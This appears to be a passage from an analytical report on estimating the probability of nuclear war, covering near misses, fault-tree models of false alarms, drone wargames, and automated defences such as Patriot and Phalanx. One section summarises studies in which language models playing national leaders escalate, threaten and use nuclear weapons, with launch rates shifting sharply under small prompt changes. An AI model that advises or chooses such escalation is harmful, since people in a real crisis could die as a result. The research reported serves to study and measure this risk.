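Near misses may support estimates of the early steps toward a catastrophe. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss that has so far always landed safe side up. A near miss is like a coin that wobbles on its edge before it falls, which gives more information than one that lands flat. Hellman also uses the example of Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crash before July 2000. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal crash, a burst tyre ruptured a tank and the fuel caught fire. Years earlier, an analyst could have measured how often the first steps of that accident occurred.

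Hellman's analysis of 2008 applies this idea to a nuclear war that begins with a crisis over Cuba. He sets out the calculation in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a course handout:

1. Three events in 50 years could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year. They were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe.
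2. One of the three led to a major crisis, so the probability at this step is a third. Multiplying by 6% gives one crisis every 50 years, or 2% a year.
3. A crisis of that kind has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon.
4. The first use has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war.

Multiplying the four inputs gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of nuclear war a year. Hellman calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every cause except a crisis like the Cuban one. It is a lower bound only if the inputs are about right, and two of them are judgements about events that have never happened.

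The steps based on history are also weaker than they look. Multiplying 3/50 by 1/3 gives 1/50, or 2% a year. The number of starting events cancels out, so ten such events with one crisis would have given the same result. The estimate therefore rests on one crisis in 50 years. A standard 95% interval for a single event in that time runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year, far wider than the 1% to 4% that Hellman considers arguable. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he merges the two steps into one estimate of how often major crises occur.

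The chapter puts the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year, meaning between about a third of a percent and 3%. Hellman thinks 10% is too high because 66 years have passed without such a war. He thinks 0.1% is too low because at that rate the world could expect to survive for about a thousand years and through about fifteen crises like the one in 1962.

The chance of surviving fifteen such crises depends on how dangerous the original was, and the people who managed it disagreed about that. John F. Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1%. Given one such crisis in 66 years, Kennedy's estimate implies an annual risk of war from major crises of 0.5% to 0.8%, and Bundy's implies 0.015%.

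Hellman gives Bundy's figure little weight because the president's advisers did not know how many nuclear weapons they faced. The Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, and Soviet submarines near the American blockade carried nuclear torpedoes. This is a good reason to think Bundy underestimated the danger, but it doesn't show by how much. Kennedy did not know about the weapons either.

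### Barrett, Baum and Hostetler on false alarms

Barrett and colleagues study a narrower route to war, in which the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They call this inadvertent nuclear war, using "inadvertent" much as Maas and colleagues do. Their model is a fault tree, which starts from a mistaken launch and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For each combination, the expected number of mistaken launches a year is the annual number of alarms multiplied by the probability that an alarm reaches the leaders and the probability that they then launch. The sum over all combinations and both countries is λ, and the annual probability of at least one mistaken launch is 1 − e^(−λ).

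In calm periods, an alarm needs confirmation from a second type of sensor before it reaches the leaders, but during a crisis a single sensor's alarm may be enough if officers cannot explain it in time. The time available is at most half an hour for a missile launched from the other country's territory, and almost none for one launched from a nearby submarine.

Because they know few of the inputs well, Barrett and colleagues give each a range and run the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The chance of a crisis beginning in a given year, for example, lies between 0 and 6%, with 2% the most likely value, which they take from Hellman. They also run a version in which leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times. The results in the preprint, which differs in places from the journal article, are these:

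| Annual probability of a mistaken launch | Leaders might launch at any time | Leaders might launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

Crises account for about half of the mean risk in the first column, even though the inputs imply that a crisis is under way only about 0.16% of the time. In the model, if both countries credibly moved their missile submarines away from each other's coasts, the extra minutes gained would reduce the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3%.

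Barrett and colleagues check their result against the historical record. Because there was no mistaken launch in the 37 years from 1975, they can reject a mean estimate above 8% with 95% confidence. Their own mean of 2% is well below that limit, but so is almost any figure an analyst might propose, and they accept that the test is weak.

The probability that leaders would launch has the least evidence. Barrett and colleagues know of just one alarm that led a president to consider launching. In 1995 Russian warning systems picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the Russian leadership decided to wait. For steps at which no failure has occurred, the model starts by assuming, as in the drone example above, that every probability is equally likely. With one alarm and no launch, this gives an average of one in three. Anyone who thinks that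 a president would almost never launch on a warning will find that far too high, and one case is too little evidence to show whether they are right.

The assumption also means that halving the number of alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half. With fewer alarms, there are fewer recorded occasions on which officers stopped one, so the model gives a higher probability that the next alarm will reach the leaders.

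### Disputed and missing cases

A fuller list of incidents would help only if analysts could agree on how close each one came to war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 historical incidents and sorts the ways a nuclear war could begin into 14 scenarios, including crises, conventional wars, accidental detonations and events that look like an attack. In one of the incidents, in 1960, American radar detected the moon rising, and warning systems reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty (also described in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*).

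Baum and colleagues deliberately give no probability. They think any figure would require considerable guesswork because experts disagree about how serious the incidents were. They cite one study arguing that many incidents came very close to nuclear war and another arguing that none has since 1945.

Estimates can differ widely even for a single incident, such as when American ships forced a Soviet submarine to surface during the Cuban crisis. In one account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, the captain lost his temper but never came close to using the weapon. If the first account is correct, Hellman suggests a probability of about 25% that the crew would have fired. If the second is correct, the probability should be close to zero. No statistical method can resolve this, because the disagreement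 is about what happened on the submarine.

A near miss can also look like evidence of safety, since someone did stop it. An event tree accounts for both how often alarms occur and how often people stop them. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) explains that analysts can update an estimate after a false alarm as they would after other evidence. Suppose that NORAD had held a seventh threat assessment conference between 1977 and 1983 and had again found the alarm false. The estimated rate of such alarms would rise by 17%, while the estimated chance that one reaches the president would fall from 1 in 8 to 1 in 9. The extra alarm would therefore raise the estimated rate of alarms that reach the president, which is the product of the two, by about 4%.

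In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, James Scouras (2019) objects more broadly that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. He is especially critical of a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office, in which respondents put the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at anywhere from 0 to 100%. Barrett and colleagues used that survey to estimate how often terrorists might cause a false alarm. They concede that it probably overstates the risk, but terrorism contributes so little to their total that a better figure would hardly change it. An event tree at least lets critics see which guesses to challenge, and Scouras's objection is stronger against the steps that most affect the results, which are the leaders' decision to launch and, in Hellman's case, the last two steps.

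Secrecy also distorts the counts. NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to assume that the old rates still held. Political scientist Andrew Bennett warns that lists of close calls will remain biased and incomplete as long as governments keep the records classified.

The effect of a missing incident on the estimate depends on how far the incident escalated. If there were really 600 incidents of the kind that Baum and colleagues catalogued, and none led to war, the 95% upper limit on the risk per incident would fall from 5% to 0.5%. The annual limit would stay the same, because there would be ten times as many incidents. A secret case in which a leader nearly launched would raise the estimate.

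The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If a war would leave nobody to study the record, every surviving analyst sees a record without one, however high the risk was. Years without such a war are still some evidence that the risk is low. If 100 worlds had an annual risk of 4.2% and another 100 had a risk of 0.5%, about three of the first group and 67 of the second would remain after 79 years. An analyst who knows only that their own world has survived therefore has some reason to think that it is one of the safer ones.

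Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, but the dispute matters little here. A war that killed one million people, the illustration's threshold for a catastrophe, would leave many analysts alive to record it. The problem becomes serious only for estimates of human extinction or something close to it.

### Applying a human record to machines

People made the decisive choices in all of these near misses. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) points out that a computer in Petrov's position would have followed protocol. As an extreme case, suppose that a computer had controlled American missiles from 1977 to 1983 and launched whenever two types of sensor confirmed an alarm. It would have launched six times. No competent designer would build such a system, but we cannot tell from this record how many of the six alarms a better-designed machine would have stopped, because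 officers stopped them all.

Human judgement has also caused some of the danger. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. The general in command had ordered his forces not to fire without his permission, but his deputies could not reach him in time and gave the order themselves. An automated battery that required his permission would not have fired.

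The American side of the same incident supports the opposite conclusion. Four days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2. When a site did shoot one down, Kennedy changed his mind. A system programmed with the earlier decision would have attacked the site and the Soviet soldiers there.

Past incidents are therefore more useful for estimating some steps than others. Counts of sensor errors are still useful if the new weapon has similar sensors and works in similar conditions. Trump's restraint in 2019 is relevant as long as a leader still decides whether to retaliate. To estimate the chance of an armed response, an analyst has to study the machine itself, for instance by feeding it the sensor data from old false alarms and counting how often it would have fired. The alarms should include some that the developers have never seen, since they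 may well have designed the software to recognise the famous ones.

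## Estimating the steps from simulated crises

An engineer can test a weapon on old sensor data to see when it would fire. The later steps of the event tree, in which governments decide whether to retaliate and when to stop, need other evidence. Real cases are few and differ in many ways at once. For example, we can't tell whether Trump would still have called off his strike on Iran in 2019 if the lost drone had been a crewed aircraft, because the incident happened only once.

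Researchers can replay a simulated crisis many times and change one detail, such as whether an aircraft has a crew. If the players then behave differently, and there are enough of them to rule out chance, the detail is probably the cause. However, a simulation can't show how often something would happen in the real world, because its designers decide that there will be a crisis, how severe it is and often which moves are available. If half the teams in a game go to war, that doesn't mean half of all such crises would end in war.

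### Losing a drone or a crewed aircraft

Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) studied the retaliation step by having national-security professionals play through a crisis in which an opponent shoots down an American military aircraft. He told some groups, chosen at random, that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew, and kept the scenario otherwise identical. The groups that lost a drone escalated less, he wrote in War on the Rocks. According to *The Remote Revolution*, the Pardee School's report of a talk he gave at Boston University, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate. He also checked the wargame results with a survey experiment.

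This is fairly good evidence that replacing crewed aircraft with drones makes a reply less likely. The players were assigned to groups at random, so differences in temperament are unlikely to explain the result, and the players resembled the people who would advise a real government.

However, Lin-Greenberg's *Game of Drones* also argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but less intense, because leaders risk less by sending them. Its wargames begin after an aircraft has been lost, so they can't show how many more aircraft a state would lose if it relied on drones.

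It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond the players. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) asked whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond to a shootdown as these participants did. An analyst estimating the risk between two rivals needs the probability that each would reply. The finding also applies only where officers decide on the reply, not where weapons have standing orders to return fire.

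People have also played games about particular doctrines, including a Hoover Institution game on a defensive system, a RAND game with autonomous forces and a CSIS study of officers advised by AI.

### Language models as national leaders

Wargames with human players are expensive, and few researchers can assemble enough officers to repeat one many times. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can play hundreds of games in hours. Their decisions are also worth studying for themselves, because armed forces are beginning to use such models for analysis and advice.

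*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes simulations in which language models ran eight fictional nations for 14 days. All eight nations in a game used the same model, and each day a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Each of the five models tested played ten games in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

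Every model escalated at the start, even in the neutral scenario, and all of them built up their armed forces. Some runs escalated suddenly, in ways the researchers could not predict. Nuclear strikes were rare among the models trained to follow instructions and human preferences. In the neutral scenario, they were about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, but it took so many actions that it averaged 1.2 strikes per game. GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions.

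GPT-4 and Claude 2 each played 30 games without launching a nuclear weapon. By the rule of three, that excludes only launch rates above about 10% per game. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and expect different prompts to change the results.

When they answer one question at a time, newer models still choose nuclear threats quite often but seldom choose nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 76 scenarios about nuclear crises. The models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

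Jensen and colleagues could repeat the questions, so they could measure the effect of single changes. When they named North Korea instead of the United States as the state the model was advising, the average combined share of nuclear threats and nuclear use rose from 10% to 31%. Part of that gap may be sensible, since nuclear states have different doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had less effect. The share rose significantly in only three of the eight models, and by at most 8 percentage points.

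The models were also inconsistent. Each one answered every question five times, with the options in a random order, and gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. A single playthrough is therefore weak evidence of what a model tends to do.

### What the 95% figure measures

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, the most widely discussed study of 2026, found far more nuclear use. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. Every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

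*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting weapons on alert or setting one off as a demonstration, in 95% of these games. In Payne's paper, at least one side did so in 100% of games, and both sides did in 95%. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons, in 95% of games. Both of Payne's 95% figures correspond to 20 of 21 games, which makes them easy to confuse.

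The figure for nuclear use may be too high because it can count threats as use. Payne gives every option a score, which the models do not see, and counts any move scoring 450 or more as tactical use. But two of the moves above that line, at 850 and 950, are only threats to attack cities. The paper mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three separate games and no strike followed in any of them, actual use occurred in 17 of 21 games, or 81%, which is still a very high rate.

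All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models' moves reached that level three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases came from the simulation's accident rule, which gave each nuclear-level move a 5% to 15% chance of escalating further than the model intended, and which raised lower steps chosen by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, whose title reflects this two-to-one ratio, questions how Payne designed and interpreted the rule. The ratio depends on a setting Payne chose, so it is not evidence of how often real accidents happen.

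Payne's results also bear on the step at which leaders try to stop the fighting. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time, and after a move at or above the tactical threshold, only 18% of the time. (His article for the university, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives the 25% figure for tactical use.) No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

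### Why the studies disagree

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the 2026 studies, and its results cover almost the whole range from never to always.

| Study | What the model faced | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A game of up to 40 turns | Reached the tactical threshold in 1 of 6 games |
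| Payne, with a deadline | A game of up to 12 to 20 turns | Reached the tactical threshold in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | The last move of a game against a rival that cannot retaliate | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

Some of the difference comes from what each study counts. If a model had an independent 2% chance of choosing to use nuclear weapons on each turn, it would do so at least once in 33% of 20-turn games. That rate could explain nuclear use in one game out of six, but hardly in eight out of eight.

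Much of the remaining difference in results comes from the situations simulated. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) deliberately made launching the winning move. Only one side had nuclear weapons, launching them won it the game, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition. Others were sensitive to the language of the prompt. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an apparently harmless instruction to do all reasoning in English raised the rate with the English prompt from 40% to 93%.

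Payne's game rewards escalation too. The side that makes the more escalatory move generally gains territory, in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead wins the game. Some of the scenarios also encourage escalation. In one, the models read that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that the other faces annihilation. The games with deadlines used these more threatening scenarios, while the games without deadlines used milder ones. Payne acknowledges that he therefore cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios.

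In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached a different result by letting AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The two nuclear-armed states in their border dispute avoided war, and avoided it again when the analysts gave one of them extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the analysts told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

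This suggests that the goals written into a game may cause much of the escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in its moves as well as its goals. They propose a test that would vary the goals and the type of move separately, using a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario. Until someone runs that test, an analyst should not treat Payne's rates as a fixed property of the models.

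None of these experiments included human players. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared national-security experts with language models in the same simulated US–China crisis, which had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts. The study's own wording, which Touchent quotes, is more cautious: the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". If the gap between people and models changes with the scenario, a single number for it would be misleading.

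### Objections to simulated evidence

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models show how the models behave and offer little insight into a war that humans control. The models learned from strategic writing, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat. They also learned from official nuclear doctrine, in which governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. So the models may just be imitating what they have read. League and Dawson saw similar behavior in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

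Simulated crises played by a language model can help predict the advice a ministry would get from that model, because the model's habits would shape the advice too, wherever they came from. That reasoning doesn't help an analyst who wants to know what a human leader would do. Running the game a thousand times doesn't help either, because it only gives a more precise measurement of the same model, including its biases.

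The effect of prompts and menus of options is harder to dismiss, because one sentence changed Touchent's results so much. Rivera and colleagues point out that real operators would also give a model goals and background, so some steering is realistic. Jensen and colleagues tested their menu by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, and across all topics most of the alternatives they proposed resembled an option already on the list. The menu is therefore a smaller worry in Jensen's study, but nobody has shown the same for Payne's.

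Human players know that no one will die. League and Dawson think that games give players a strong bias towards action. Comparing two versions of the same game removes that bias if it affects both equally, which is the main reason to trust the difference between their results more than either result alone. But the bias may differ between versions. The death of a real pilot would probably anger a government more than a fictional death angers a player, so Lin-Greenberg's games could understate the gap between drones and crewed aircraft.

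Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that language models may not inherit this restraint. If he is right, models that give advice in a real crisis would also lack it, so their lack of fear in a simulation may be realistic.

No armed force has said it would let a chatbot decide whether to fight. Payne himself writes that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT", and Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. The usual reply is that the danger comes from the advice models give. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials who rely on a model may come to carry out its proposals with little thought. Models are already entering military training. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame that tested an AI-powered adversary in a conflict between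 Russia and NATO in the Arctic. None of this shows how often a leader would follow a model's advice in a crisis, which an estimate also needs.

### Carrying a result into the event tree

Lin-Greenberg's experiment can serve as a worked case. The earlier illustration had 20 incidents a year and a 0.3 probability of a reply, which gave an annual risk of war of 1.2%. Suppose that the 0.3 applies to crewed aircraft and that an analyst wants the value for drones. What the games can supply is the ratio between the two conditions:

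*c* for drones = *c* for crewed aircraft × (share of drone teams that retaliate ÷ share of crewed-aircraft teams that retaliate)

Taken literally, the result reported in the talk gives a ratio of zero, which would mean that no state ever retaliates for a drone. A limited number of games can't establish that. The rule used earlier for drone incidents, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives a more cautious share for each condition. The ratio then depends on how many teams played, and the team numbers below are invented to show how much.

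| Teams in each condition | Ratio | Probability of a reply for drones | Annual risk of war with 20 incidents | Incidents a year that bring the risk back to 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.40% | 60 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 0.05 | 0.20% | 120 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0.027 | 0.11% | 220 |

The last column matters because drones may also cause more incidents. With five teams in each condition, switching to drones would make a state safer unless incidents rose more than sixfold. The games don't measure that rise, so the analyst has to estimate it from records of patrols and interceptions.

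A ratio of probabilities can also give impossible answers. The three drone incidents with no retaliation suggest a 20% chance of retaliation, and multiplying that by six to get the value for crewed aircraft gives 120%. Using odds avoids this problem. With five teams in each condition, the odds of retaliation are 6 to 1 for crewed aircraft and 1 to 6 for drones, a 36-fold difference. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying those by 36 gives 9 to 1, or 90%. Going from crewed aircraft to drones, the same method turns 30% into about 1.2%, compared with 5% from the simple ratio. The experiment doesn't establish which method carries over better to real crises, so the analyst should report both results.

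The absolute rates of retaliation in the simulations should not go into the tree, because they can differ from how leaders act in real crises. Every simulated team that lost a crewed aircraft retaliated, but Kennedy did not retaliate when a U-2 was shot down over Cuba in 1962.

Payne's 95% is even less suitable, because it comes from games that start in a nuclear crisis, reward escalation and have no human players. Using it for *u*, the probability that a war turns nuclear, instead of the illustration's 0.06 would raise the probability that a war becomes a catastrophe from 0.05 to 0.57, and the annual risk of catastrophe from 0.06% to about 0.7%.

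Results from language models can enter the tree only where a model gives advice or makes the decision. Let *h* be the share of crises in which leaders do what the software recommends. The probability that they fail to stop the exchanges is then:

*f* = (1 − *h*) × *f* for leaders alone + *h* × *f* for the software

Suppose an experiment with people and models in the same scenario found the software twice as likely to keep fighting, so that its probability of doing so is 0.2 and the leaders' is 0.1. If leaders follow the software in one crisis in five, *f* rises to 0.12 and the annual risk of war goes from 1.2% to 1.4%. If they always follow it, the risk doubles to 2.4%. A game between models can't be used to estimate *h*, because *h* depends on the state's doctrine and on how its officials treat the advice.

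## Judging a purely defensive doctrine

A defensive-only doctrine has a much longer record than the other three. Since about 1980, navies have carried guns that can shoot down missiles automatically, so analysts can judge the doctrine by what these weapons have done as well as by wargames.

### The case for it

Militaries usually automate a defence to make it react faster. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby.

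Besides limiting incidents to a small area, the doctrine should lower the probabilities at other steps in the event tree. An object already flying at a ship is better evidence of an attack than, say, troops moving near a border. If the weapon fires by mistake, the target is often a missile or a drone with nobody aboard, and Lin-Greenberg's players were far less willing to retaliate for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

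A defence that works can also give leaders a reason to hold back. In April 2024 Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of them, and Israel replied with one small strike. Its government would have found such restraint much harder if hundreds of people had died. The two countries were at war by June 2025, but a failed defence might have started that war a year earlier.

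As far as public records show, no automated defence has started a war. By the rule of three, some 46 years without such a war rule out only rates above about 6.5% a year. The record also comes largely from crews who reserved the automatic mode for emergencies. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, argues that the urgent issue is now the use of modern AI in a wider range of settings than older, more bounded systems were used in, rather than autonomy itself. If so, the record is weaker evidence about the defences that states are building now.

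### How a defence selects its targets

Phalanx has the simplest rules. In automatic mode, its radar measures an object's speed and course, and the gun fires if the object is coming in fast enough and could hit the ship. Phalanx does not check who launched the object. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground.

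Identifying threats is harder for Patriot, an American missile system that defends wider areas, because friendly aircraft often fly in the same airspace. Its radar tracks the objects in range, and its software compares each flight path with stored descriptions of threats. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the inputs. Patriot also sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If a track fits a threat and no answer comes back, the system marks it as hostile on the screen. The crew can then launch an interceptor or, in automatic mode, let the system launch one.

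All three systems infer an attack from how an object moves, so the argument that they fire only at things already attacking depends on that inference being right.

### *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootings

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's investigation, blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. An operator had also probably picked up a military code from an aircraft still on the ground and attached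 it to the airliner.

This case is a poor argument against automation. Software using the recorded altitude would not have made the same mistake, though it might still have fired at an aircraft that approached a warship in battle and did not answer warnings.

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software mistook a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew trusted the software and fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes several failures that contributed. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's equipment for answering coded identification queries had failed,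 probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler query that might have identified the aircraft. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

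In early April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it.

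Patriot's rate of friendly fire looks very different when measured per flight than per engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the invasion and nine enemy missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500. But American Patriot units fired at only 11 targets, so 18% of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very low error rate per flight meant that a large share of the shots were mistakes. Patriot probably destroyed all nine missiles, and the board still called its missile defence a substantial success.

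Both the *Vincennes* case and the Patriot shootings reached the step in the event tree where an armed response could follow, but none did, for different reasons. The *Vincennes* had killed 290 people, and Iran had a state to retaliate against. But Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of war with Iraq, and the US Navy had destroyed several of its vessels that April. It took its case to the UN Security Council and the International Court of Justice, and accepted a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks after the shooting. Iran might have retaliated if it had been stronger and not already at war.

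The Patriot batteries hit aircraft from their own coalition. British and American investigators shared evidence, and no government had reason to retaliate. An analyst can therefore use these cases to estimate the probabilities of a misreading and an armed response, but not the probability of retaliation.

### Telling defence from offence

Even a defence that never misfires can frighten a rival. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, and the other responds in kind. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

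| | States can tell defence from offence | States cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Defence is easier | The safest case, since a state can protect itself without threatening anyone | Some suspicion, but each side can often be secure without endangering the other |
| Attack is easier | No dilemma, though an aggressor may still attack | The most dangerous case, since every precaution looks like preparation for an attack |

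The argument for defensive-only autonomy depends on the conditions in the top left cell. Those conditions are plausible for a Phalanx, which can't reach much beyond the ship it protects, but less so for mobile missile batteries. Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft weapons have to wait for the enemy to come to them. Anti-aircraft missiles can also be used to attack directly, as Russia has done by firing S-300s at ground targets in Ukraine.

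How a military organises its programmes does little to reassure a rival that they are defensive. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, created a single manager for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems". A single manager may be an efficient way to buy drones, but having one makes it harder for an outsider to tell from budgets and staffing whether a programme is defensive.

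### Shields and retaliation

A good missile defence can also threaten a rival's second-strike capability. Suppose a state has 200 nuclear warheads and its rival has a shield that stops 80% of incoming warheads. If the state launched all of them, 40 would get through. If the rival struck first and destroyed 90% of the warheads on the ground, only 20 would be left to launch and four would get through. The shield protects much better against what remains after a first strike than against a full attack, so it looks most useful to an attacker.

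To be sure of landing 20 warheads after a first strike, the smaller state would need an arsenal of 1,000. It could instead hide its launchers better, build weapons that fly around the shield, or plan to launch on warning. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, partly to avoid such an arms race. The United States left the treaty in 2002. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American defences, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

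This objection applies to shields that protect a whole country or its nuclear forces. Iron Dome and Phalanx cannot stop intercontinental missiles. Golden Dome, the planned American national shield, is meant to, but its effect depends on whether the United States builds it and how many interceptors it has. *Defense Daily's Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles* mentions a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States has lost between half and two thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025. A depleted stock makes the shield less of a threat to other countries' ability to retaliate, but it also gives the owner a reason to destroy enemy launchers before they fire, which would end the defensive-only doctrine.

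### Firing first in a crowded crisis

An automated defence may also fire the first shot of a war. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, built a wargame around this possibility and ran it between August 2023 and November 2024, according to the archive record *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024).

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game in which 214 players, in 48 teams, acted as senior officials advising the American president. Chinese militia boats were crowding a US carrier group near Taiwan and had fired light weapons at a helicopter. The group's commander wanted to switch on a new AI system that linked all its ships' defences. The organisers told the players that the system would be 25% to 30% more effective if it ran fully automatically. They told some teams, chosen at random, that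 tests had found it 95% to 99% accurate, and told others 70% to 85%. Each team then recommended when the ships could fire and how much the AI could decide.

The script had the president switch the system on regardless of what the teams advised. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer opened fire on the boats and caused significant Chinese casualties. The teams then had to plan the American response while China either called for calm or moved to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan.

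In a later version, the players took the Chinese side. Keating took part in a session, described in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), in which the system opened fire on an American ship even though every group had kept a human in the loop.

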